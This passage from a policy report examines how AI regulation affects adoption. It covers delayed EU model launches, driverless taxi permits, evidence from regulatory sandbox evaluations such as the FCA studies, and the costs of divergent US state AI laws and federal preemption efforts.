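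In a survey of small technology firms by The App Association, a trade group, six in ten firms in the EU and the UK reported delayed access to the most advanced models. This is compatible with the GovAI count, because one late model can affect many firms. According to *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), nearly 60% of small European firms also blamed regulation for delays in developing their own products, compared with 44% of American ones. The difference of about 16 points is a better guide to the effect of stricter European rules than the 60%. More than a third of the European developers also said they had removed or weakened features to comply, which launch dates don't show.

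### Language, market size and strategy

The rollout of OpenAI's Operator is a rough test of two other explanations, language and market size. In February 2025 OpenAI extended it to Brazil, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and other countries, about three weeks before it reached the EU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Language cannot easily explain why Japan and Brazil got it before English-speaking Ireland. Market size doesn't explain why Singapore got it before the EU, which has about 75 times as many people.

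Language may have mattered more for Apple Intelligence. The update that brought it to iPhones in the EU also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so even without the DMA, Apple might have waited until then to launch widely there. But it would have had no reason to withhold the English version from users in Ireland.

A delay can also have both commercial and regulatory causes. A company without enough computing power for a worldwide launch has to launch later in some countries, and it may choose those where the legal work takes longest. Without the law, these countries would get the product sooner, but others might have to wait instead.

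Bargaining is the hardest explanation to test. Bill Echikson, a technology policy fellow quoted by Fortune (2025), mainly blames uncertainty about penalties but thinks companies may also be "making a political point about overregulation". The proposals that Apple and the Commission exchanged would help settle the question for Siri AI by showing whether Apple turned down a workable way to launch.

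### Driverless taxis

The law can delay the adoption of driverless taxis more directly than that of chatbots, because driverless taxis need permission to use public roads before anyone can ride in them. Even with permission, a company may not offer a service.

| Country | Permission | Service |
|---|---|---|
| United States | State by state | Waymo open to the public in Phoenix since October 2020 |
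| China | City by city; Wuhan and Chongqing allowed paid rides with nobody at the wheel in August 2022 | Baidu began in both cities that month |
| Germany | National law in force since July 2021 | Trials in Hamburg still used safety drivers in mid-2025 |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act, May 2024, which needs further rules | In 2025 the government planned paid pilots from spring 2026 and full rules in 2027 |

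Demirer dates Germany's authorisation of driverless taxis to 2025, but national law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Germany passed that law before Wuhan and Chongqing issued their permits, yet the two Chinese cities had paid service years ahead of Germany. An operator in Germany needs a federal permit for the vehicle, local approval for the area and a person who supervises the vehicle remotely. It also needs a car that can drive itself well enough, which the law could not provide. The leading developers were American and Chinese companies, and they started in their home countries.

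On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets, where its cars provided more than half a million rides a week.

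Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis. If that holds in other cities and the rides replace trips with a human driver, delaying the service there means more injuries.

That average is weak evidence of how the cars behave at freeway construction sites, so it doesn't show that California was wrong. But passengers who can no longer take driverless cars on the freeway may ride with human drivers instead, who may be more dangerous. To judge the ban, researchers would need crash rates for human and driverless cars on freeways, including at closures.

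### What a few months' delay is worth

The cost of a late launch depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Suppose that an AI assistant gains 100,000 users a month for a year and then stays at 1.2 million, and that each user benefits by €10 a month. (These figures are invented.) If it launches three months late and then grows at the same pace, Europeans eventually lose three months of use at its full size:

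3 × 1,200,000 × €10 = €36 million.

If they catch up as soon as it launches, they lose only the use they would have made of it in the first three months, when the number of users would have grown from zero to 300,000:

½ × 3 × 300,000 × €10 = €4.5 million.

If a rival product already on sale provides nine tenths of the benefit, both losses shrink to a tenth.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whether the company changes the product before launch. Suppose the assistant has a flaw that would expose the private data of 1% of users, at a cost of €500 each. With 1.2 million users, the harm is €6 million. If the company uses the three months to fix the flaw, the delay is worthwhile when users catch up quickly, but not when the whole growth path shifts. If the company launches the product unchanged, the delay only postpones most of the harm.

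Rules can also delay tools meant to protect users. Taylor Wessing reports that in 2024 Meta left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of a test of facial recognition for checking users' identity. A Meta executive said European regulation can slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools like this". The delay protects people's biometric data but may allow fraud that the tool would have prevented.

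Estimating the effects of a delayed launch would require monthly user numbers by country, data on what people used in the meantime, a record of how the American and European versions differed, and the rate of incidents in each version. The companies hold most of this information. A staggered launch helps, because problems among American users in the first months give an idea of what European users avoided. If harms come to light only through use, as in Gans's model, European regulators can also learn from those months, but only if companies report what went wrong.

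## Regulatory sandboxes and what evaluations of them found

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator learns how a new product behaves by supervising a test of it, usually with a small number of customers, before it goes on general sale. Supporters expect this to speed up adoption, because the company finds out what the law requires and buyers know that a regulator has looked at the product.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, announced the first sandbox in 2015. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. The best evidence still comes from the FCA's sandbox, but it covers financial technology in general, and only some of the products use AI.

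### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has an app that uses AI to decide how much of a customer's pay to move into savings. In the process that Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) describe in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, it would go through these steps:

1. The company applies, with a plan for the test that says what would count as success.
2. The FCA selects products that are new, benefit UK consumers and improve on what is already on sale. The company must also need the FCA's help.
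3. A case officer helps the company design the test and its safeguards, such as how customers get their money back if something goes wrong.
4. The FCA grants a restricted authorisation, which lets the company serve a limited number of customers.
5. The company runs the test under supervision and reports regularly.
6. After six months, the company submits a final report and leaves. It can apply for permission to operate without the restrictions, agree with the FCA that it needs no permission, or change its business model.

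The AI Act's sandboxes start in much the same way. The provider and the authority agree on a written plan, and the provider tests its system under supervision. At the end, the provider receives written proof of what it did and an exit report, but neither gives it permission to sell the system. Most providers of high-risk systems don't need permission, because they assess their own compliance. If authorities examine the system later, they must take the exit report into account, which should make the process faster.

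### Relaxing rules or explaining them

Many regulatory sandboxes relax few rules or none. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice*, a dissertation chapter by Fahy (2022), reports that the FCA can ask less of a company with 50 customers than of one with 5,000, but cannot exempt anyone from financial legislation. The data protection authorities of Norway, France and Denmark offer only advice, because the GDPR doesn't let them grant exemptions. The UK's data protection sandbox also gives advice without suspending the law. Singapore's sandbox for testing generative AI connects companies with specialist testers.

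Other governments do relax rules for sandbox participants. Utah's 2024 AI law lets the state agree to reduced penalties for a participating company. A 2025 Texas law lets participants test AI systems for up to 36 months without some state licences. Since 2019, South Korea has run sandboxes that can suspend a rule during a trial.

The AI Act is somewhere in between. Under Article 57, participants remain liable for any damage, but authorities may not fine them if they keep to the plan and follow official guidance in good faith. This protection is limited because most of the Act's duties apply only once a system is on the market or in use, after the test is over. It could matter more for privacy law, which applies to personal data during the test. If a data protection authority helps supervise the test and gives advice, the Act bars it from imposing fines too, although it is doubtful whether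 the Act can limit that authority's powers under the GDPR.

Since the FCA mainly gives advice and adjusts its requirements to the size of the test, its sandbox provides little evidence about the effect of suspending rules altogether.

### Money raised after entering the sandbox

The FCA admitted companies in cohorts roughly every six months, so economists can compare a company that has just entered with one that will enter later. Because both wanted to join and the FCA accepted both, the comparison avoids much of the bias from differences between companies that join a sandbox and companies that don't.

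*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering a sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Entry also improved their chances of survival and increased their patenting.

The main sample in the 2020 version of the study covers 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019, out of the 118 companies the FCA accepted in the first five cohorts. In an average quarter, a start-up had a 6.1% chance of raising capital. Entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, a 50% increase. If quarters are independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years rises from about 40% to 54%.

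The 15% estimate is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the unit used to measure funding. Most start-ups raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. A start-up that goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million then shows an increase of 0.7 if amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. Methods designed for data with many zeros also showed a positive effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

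A comparison of 54 participants with 158 similar companies that never entered gave almost the same estimate, 15.1%. Cornelli and colleagues also found that early and late entrants followed similar trends before entry. These checks cannot rule out that companies apply when their product is nearly ready, which is also when investors would become interested even without a sandbox.

The effect was largest in the third quarter after entry and had disappeared after about two years, so the companies might have raised some of the extra money later anyway.

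### Less doubt among investors or lower legal costs

A sandbox could attract investment by reassuring investors who cannot judge a company's quality. It could also make the company cheaper to run, because the case officer gives advice for which it would otherwise pay a lawyer. Cornelli and colleagues looked for results that would fit one explanation better than the other:

- **Age.** Companies less than five years old gained from the sandbox, while older ones gained little. Investors know least about young companies.
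- **New investors.** The number of first-time investors in a deal rose by 30%, and the share of American investors also rose. These investors probably knew less about the company than its existing British backers did.
- **Speed.** Funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry. If investors had gradually learned about the company from its results, it should have risen more slowly.
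- **Legal experience.** Companies gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because they needed the case officer's advice less.

The first three results suggest that the sandbox reduced investors' doubts, and the last suggests that it reduced legal costs. But some of these results fit both explanations. A young company usually has little legal experience, so free advice is worth more to it. A chief executive who knows financial law may also reassure investors without the FCA's help.

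A test takes about six months, so the investors who responded first could not yet have known how it had gone. They were reacting to the news that the FCA had accepted the company.

### Whether participants were better companies from the start

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They matched each participant with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year, then compared the participants with these start-ups and with the participants' own record before entry.

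| | Matched companies | Participants before entry | Participants after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the company raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 11 | 19 | 25 |

Participants were ahead of other companies before they entered the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change in participants' fundraising or size afterwards, once they allowed for differences such as age and industry. They conclude that the sandbox does more to select good companies than to improve them. Stronger companies may be more likely to apply, or the FCA may be good at choosing them, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

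With only 38 participants in the fundraising sample, however, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its margin of error for the change after entry runs from about −8 to +6 percentage points, which includes the 3.1 points that Cornelli and colleagues found. The studies are therefore compatible if the sandbox adds a few points to every company's chances, but not if it raises them all by half, which would add almost 10 points for companies that start at 19.6%.

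Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with a company's age and location and the chief executive's sex, while Hellmann and colleagues only adjusted for age and location. The samples also differ, because Hellmann and colleagues looked at most three years before and after entry and left out companies over seven years old.

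The sandbox also seems to have helped companies outside it. When a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that competitors can copy a solution that the regulator has accepted. In equity crowdfunding, for example, the first regulated platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same.

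This evidence is weaker than the comparison of companies. It covers around 20 industries, and the results were significant for only some of the time lags the researchers tested. An industry that is about to grow may also send more companies to the sandbox. But if companies outside the sandbox do benefit, comparing participants with them underestimates the sandbox's effect.

### What companies said they gained

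Fahy interviewed 21 financial technology companies, 15 of which had taken part in the FCA's sandbox, and received questionnaires from 32. More than half of the interviewees said the test was mainly about whether they could offer the product legally, rather than whether the technology worked. A third of the questionnaire respondents wanted to join the sandbox to make sure they complied with the law, and half as many wanted a cheaper, easier or faster authorisation.

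Some companies were developing products that no rules covered, or for which the FCA had not yet explained how existing rules applied. They waited until the rules were clear, as the model of waiting predicts. The sandbox rarely gave them definite answers. Usually, the company proposed an interpretation of the law, and the FCA indicated whether to continue or reconsider. Several companies learned from these conversations that their plans would trigger complicated requirements, so they simplified their products before spending more on them.

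Participants also gained business partners. A start-up may need a bank and an insurer before it can run even a small test, but banks and insurers often feared that the product was illegal. FCA staff sometimes introduced a company to possible partners or told those partners that the test was acceptable. In one case, an insurer agreed to go ahead after talking to the FCA. This is closer to adoption than a funding round is, because the regulator removed a legal doubt that had delayed an established company's decision.

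The interviews cannot show how common such cases are. Companies that had a good experience may have been more willing to talk, and large companies did not take part.

None of the three studies measured how many customers used the products. A company can raise more money and hire more people without selling anything. To find out whether sandboxes increased use, researchers would need several years of customer numbers for participants and for similar companies that did not take part. They would also have to check whether the customers had switched from a rival product.

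### Sandboxes for AI

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries, originally by 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and allowed the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

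Most countries were far from ready for the original date. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, the Spanish authority used this experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act, and companies outside the sandbox can use them too.

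The new deadline leaves little time before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, begin on 2 December 2027. A company that enters a sandbox on the day of the deadline and stays for six months, as in the FCA's scheme, would still be testing when the duties start. It might do better to stay out and put its system on the market before then, because the grace period would exempt it, and it would lose that exemption by spending those months in the sandbox. Makers of AI for products such as lifts have eight months longer.

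The Commission has also proposed detailed rules under which smaller companies would join the sandboxes for free, while larger ones might have to pay, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. Only systems not yet on the market, or undergoing significant changes, would be eligible. This suits providers, but an employer unsure how to use an existing hiring tool lawfully would usually have to look for help elsewhere.

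The UK has sandboxes for particular sectors. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock for AI used as a medical device. The Airlock's second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, opened a further Airlock for mental health. They aim to work out what evidence such products need.

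The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Medical device law may apply to some of these products but not others. Because many individuals already use such chatbots, the Airlock can do little to start that use, but it could affect whether the health service adopts them and whether people choose the safer ones.

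Some financial regulators now offer technology as well as advice. Firms in the second cohort of the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox get access to Anthropic's Claude (Investment Week, *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox*, 2026). This saves them money, but firms that build their products around one supplier's model may find it hard to switch later. In Hong Kong, 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses of AI agents, in areas such as fraud prevention and customer service (Cheng, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, 2026). The institutions that would use the agents are taking part, so this sandbox could provide direct evidence on adoption by recording how many of the 36 uses continue after the tests.

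Nobody appears to have evaluated an AI sandbox by comparing its participants with similar companies, as the two British studies did. A single country may have too few participants for this comparison. Suppose that 6 of 12 participants launch their product within two years, compared with 3 of 12 rejected applicants. Even if the sandbox made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Countries would have to pool their results. Regulators with more suitable applicants than places could also choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison fair.

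In September 2026 the European Commission made a non-binding proposal for common principles covering all kinds of regulatory sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. EU member states have since agreed on a recommendation that encourages joint guidance on evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

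### Objections and replies

Critics object that sandboxes favour the few companies that get in. Participants receive free advice, introductions to partners and a kind of official approval that their competitors lack. Some rejected applicants told Fahy they had failed because they could not yet explain the legal issues their product raised, or pay a lawyer to do so. The sandbox may therefore turn away the companies that need it most. But other companies said a regulator can only work usefully with applicants who understand their product and its legal problems.

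Publishing what happened in each test would reduce this advantage. Companies outside the FCA's sandbox usually cannot find out why a test failed or what conditions the FCA imposed, so they may make the same mistakes. Participants may not want competitors to read about their products, but a summary of the legal questions and answers would help other companies without revealing how the products work.

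Customers may also be less safe. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, discuss "riskwashing", or making a product look safer than it is through a superficial check. Fahy found no sign that the FCA's sandbox checks were more superficial than its usual ones, and most companies found them demanding. But some partners treated acceptance into the sandbox as proof that a product was low-risk, and some investors in Cornelli and colleagues' study seem to have reacted before the tests were over.

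A successful test is limited evidence of safety. If a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a test with 100 customers has a 90% chance of showing no harm. Keeping the test small protects the public but also limits what the regulator can learn. The FCA's tests were also not controlled experiments. Regulators therefore need to keep monitoring a product after it leaves the sandbox, especially if its harms appear only in wide use.

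The risk to customers is greater when a sandbox suspends rules that protect them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes this objection to a bill in the US Congress, arguing in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that the bill would create a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The objection is much weaker against the AI Act's sandboxes, where participants stay liable for damage and authorities can stop a test if they cannot reduce a serious risk.

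Sandboxes can also be slow. Several companies told Fahy that the FCA's sandbox was no faster or easier than the ordinary route to authorisation. In the EU, a provider must still complete its conformity assessment after leaving the sandbox. The time may be well spent if the provider would otherwise have built a system it could not legally sell, but a provider with a simple legal question would do better with a quick answer.

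Sandboxes need skilled staff. Some companies reported that less experienced officers with less authority to make decisions ran the later FCA cohorts, which made the conversations less useful. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity as one of three challenges for EU countries, along with coordination and attracting providers. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox if national authorities differ in resources.

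### Whether a few dozen companies can change national adoption

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 200,000 firms and its AI sandbox accepts 12 systems a year. All 12 reach the market, and each wins 100 business customers, half of which would not otherwise have used AI. The sandbox then adds 600 AI adopters, which raises the national adoption rate by 0.3 percentage points. The effect would be larger if one system attracted thousands of firms, and smaller if some products failed or more of the customers already counted as adopters because they used a chatbot.

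A sandbox with 12 participants could raise AI adoption more through guidance based on what the regulator learns than through the participants' products. In 2025, about 6% of EU firms gave unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI. If the guidance persuaded a third of these firms to adopt AI, the adoption rate would rise by 2 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic, because many of these firms also lacked expertise.

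In an early example from 2004, the Philippine central bank let two telecommunications companies try out mobile payments under relaxed rules and close supervision. The trial led to rules on electronic money for the whole market five years later. That is a long time for other firms to wait, particularly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Some of the companies Fahy interviewed thought the FCA's sandbox distracted the regulator from writing clear guidance for the whole sector. That criticism is fair when the regulator already knows how a rule should apply to a new product and could publish guidance, but weaker when nobody knows until someone has tried it.

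## Different rules in different places and what they cost

A company in a regulatory sandbox learns what one country's law requires of its product, but it may face other duties if it also sells elsewhere. Regulatory divergence, meaning differences between jurisdictions' rules for the same product or use, can cost a company money even when no jurisdiction's rules are very strict. It also affects adoption if suppliers decide that a market isn't worth the effort of complying.

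### One firm under two rulebooks

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool in a lenient country and is considering entering a strict one. All figures here are invented. Each customer brings in €1,000 a year after ordinary costs. Meeting the strict rules costs €200,000 a year for testing and documentation, plus €150 per customer with the compliant version for handling applicants' appeals.

The company could sell one version everywhere, built to the strict rules, and pay the €150 for its customers in the lenient country too. It could keep the old version in the lenient country, build a second one for the strict country, and spend an extra €100,000 a year maintaining it. Or it could stay out of the strict country. The table shows how entering would change its yearly profit.

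| Customers in lenient country | Customers in strict country | One version | Two versions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | +€590,000 | +€550,000 | One version |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | +€350,000 | +€550,000 | Two versions |
| 400 | 330 | +€20,500 | −€19,500 | One version |
| 2,000 | 200 | −€330,000 | −€130,000 | Stay out |

Whether the company enters depends mainly on the size of the strict market. If it enters and the lenient market has fewer than about 670 customers, selling one version in both markets is cheaper than making two. Customers in the lenient market then get a product that follows the strict rules, even though their own law doesn't require it.

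Now suppose the rules contradict each other. The strict country requires companies to keep applicants' scores for three years, and the lenient one requires them to delete the scores after one year, so no single version of the tool can satisfy both. The company in the first row builds two versions and loses only €40,000 by doing so, but the company in the third row stays out, and 330 employers cannot buy the tool.

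Splitting the strict country into ten states with 100 customers each changes nothing if one version satisfies all ten. But if each state needs its own version, a state brings in €85,000 and costs at least €100,000, so the company serves none of them. The number of laws therefore matters less than whether one product can comply with them all.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

California's regulations on automated decisions and a new Colorado law, both of which will affect American employers, start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them.

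| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which tools count | Those that make a decision without real human involvement | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
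| Areas | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare | The same, plus insurance and essential government services |
| Before use | Detailed notice, including how to opt out | Short notice that the organisation uses such a tool |
| Afterwards | Information on how the tool reached its result | Explanation of an unfavourable decision and a chance to correct wrong data |

California and Colorado are each stricter on some points. An employer in California can avoid the rules by having a recruiter who understands the tool review each result and make the decision. In Colorado, the same tool is still covered if its score influences who gets the job. But California goes further for the tools it covers, because the business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A hiring tool is exempt from this duty if it only assesses ability to do the job and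 works without unlawful discrimination. Colorado also gives people the right to request human review after an unfavourable decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

None of these differences forces an employer to break one law to obey the other. A national employer could give everyone California's notice beforehand and Colorado's explanation afterwards. It would do more than either state requires but need only one procedure.

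### State laws in force, delayed and repealed

Changes to a law over time may trouble firms more than differences between states. Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, later postponed to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The new law mostly requires notices, explanations and records, whereas the original required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination.

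Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which were also evident in federal efforts to override state laws and in the EU's agreement to postpone its AI Act. The EU's delay may therefore have contributed to Colorado's decision to loosen its law.

Employers that prepared early for Colorado's first law paid for work that the second may not require. Those that waited avoided this expense, and some may now wait again. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law too. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was suspended because of the suit.

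The table lists some of the main state laws. The dates for New York and Illinois, and for California's transparency law, come from the compliance website AI Law Tracker. The Connecticut date comes from Mills.

| State | Law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency about AI-generated content | Start date was 2 August 2026 |
| California | Automated decisions | Starts 1 January 2027 |
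| Colorado | General AI law of 2024 | Repealed before it started |
| Colorado | Automated decisions | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed |
| Connecticut | Employers must disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Illinois | AI in employment | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, on the safety of the most advanced models | Starts 1 January 2027 |
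| Texas | General AI law of 2025, mainly bans on deliberate misuse | In force since 1 January 2026 |

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count that S&P Global cites. The count is a poor measure of the burden on an employer, who may be affected by two of these laws or none. A single state's law can also matter a great deal to developers. S&P Global quotes a letter arguing that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator". As with the one-version choice in the example, a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for New York, so users in other states get whatever changes the law causes.

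### The executive order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Overriding state law, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the order requires the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose their remaining federal broadband grants.

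The Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to argue that some state laws unlawfully burden trade between states and that others conflict with existing federal regulations. The Justice Department established the task force on 9 January 2026, but it had filed no suits when the law firm Baker Botts (2026) described it some weeks later. In August the department backed xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A federal proposal in July focused on Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

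Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that the order risks creating the uncertainty that holds firms back. They find stronger evidence that unclear rules discourage investment than that rules in general do. An employer in Denver has to prepare for January without knowing whether a court will suspend the law, whether the risk of losing broadband money will lead the state to change it again, or whether Congress will replace it.

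That reasoning fits the model of waiting, but it remains a prediction. Vinals Musquera and Brennen draw on studies of research spending, patents and start-ups, and they did not measure the order's effect on AI use. A quick and clear court ruling would also end some of the uncertainty that a lawsuit creates. The share of US employers using AI kept rising during the year after the order, which suggests that everyday use was not held back much. That rise is weak evidence about the hiring and lending tools that Colorado's law covers.

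### Preemption after the November 2026 elections

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

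As described, the draft would do little for most adopters. It might override New York's rules for developers, but employers' duties in Colorado and California would probably remain because they concern the use of AI.

In September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Congress had not enacted a preemption law by early December.

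Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a desire for heavy regulation among the new members but notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard but expects the patchwork of rules to outlast them.

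A single national rule can lower costs, as its supporters say. In the example with ten states that each need their own version, it would combine ten markets that are not worth serving separately into one that is worth serving. But the gain depends on what the national rule requires. If it applied the strict duties nationwide, the company with 2,000 lenient customers and 1,000 strict ones would earn €200,000 a year less than it does with two versions. Business lobbies that ask for a uniform rule usually mean a lenient one.

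If Congress preempted state AI laws without replacing them, it would remove both their costs and their protections. Employers might still face legal uncertainty, because discrimination law would still apply. Colorado's law sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the employer when a tool discriminates. Without that law, an employer in Colorado would have less paperwork but would be less sure what it might owe. Congress would also lose the chance to compare different states' rules before choosing one if it acted early.

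### What the patchwork has cost so far

Nobody appears to have measured the cost of differing state AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaint is fair, but without that analysis the Chamber also has no official figure to support its view that the rules are too burdensome.

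Crenshaw is more specific about uncertainty. Colorado's attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but the promise doesn't bind later decisions and gives no examples. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, or else a grace period or staged dates. Firms already have some protection, because until 2030 the attorney general must give them 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

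Estimates of what the patchwork of state laws costs deserve the same suspicion as the €31 billion figure for the AI Act. Multiplying the cost of one law by fifty, as a lobby could, overstates the total, because a firm that has written a notice for California can reuse some of that work in Colorado. The relevant figure is the additional cost of the second law. Researchers could ask employers with staff in both states how many hours they spent complying with each law, then compare their use of hiring tools with that of similar employers in only one state. They would need to start collecting the data before January.

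### One European regulation, many authorities

The AI Act avoids part of the American problem. Once a high-risk system passes its conformity assessment, the provider can sell it in all 27 EU countries. A company with 100 potential customers in each of ten small EU countries can treat them as one market of 1,000.

Enforcement is less uniform. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and they may differ in staff, expertise and strictness. When they disagree about restricting a system, the Commission can decide, but that takes time. National authorities already enforce the GDPR differently. For example, only Italy's authority used it to suspend ChatGPT.

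The EU AI Act doesn't replace other laws that apply to the same product. A hiring tool also falls under the GDPR, discrimination law and each country's labour law. Article 2 of the Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A firm with offices in Munich and Milan may therefore need separate talks with staff representatives in each country, even if it buys a single tool that complies with the Act. National differences may be smaller for products that don't concern workers, such as credit scoring systems.

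### How far EU rules spread abroad

Scholars call the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari describes how the Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for it in data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies whose disclosures cite the AI Act, 47% are headquartered outside the EU.

That percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, refer to the Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is 3% of the whole sample. American companies make up 35% of those 96, or roughly 34 companies.

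The Act covers many foreign companies, so a foreign headquarters doesn't prove Hajdari's claim that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow it. A software firm in Seattle with customers in Paris may cite the Act because, like a firm in Lyon, it has to comply. A citation in a report doesn't show whether the Seattle firm also applies the rules to its customers in Texas, which would be evidence that the rules spread.

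Mentioning the Act is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Companies that mention it tend to have an AI plan and board oversight, and these are more common among the non-EU ones than the EU ones. But well-run companies may be more likely both to have a plan and to mention the law. Only 12.4% of all the companies have a policy that a person must review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to carry it out. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

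One would expect this pattern if companies extended only the cheap parts of a foreign law to their operations elsewhere. A written policy is a fixed cost, so applying it worldwide adds little expense, whereas human review costs more with every decision. But the same figures would also appear if companies were waiting for the high-risk duties to begin, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

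### The Carolina Principles

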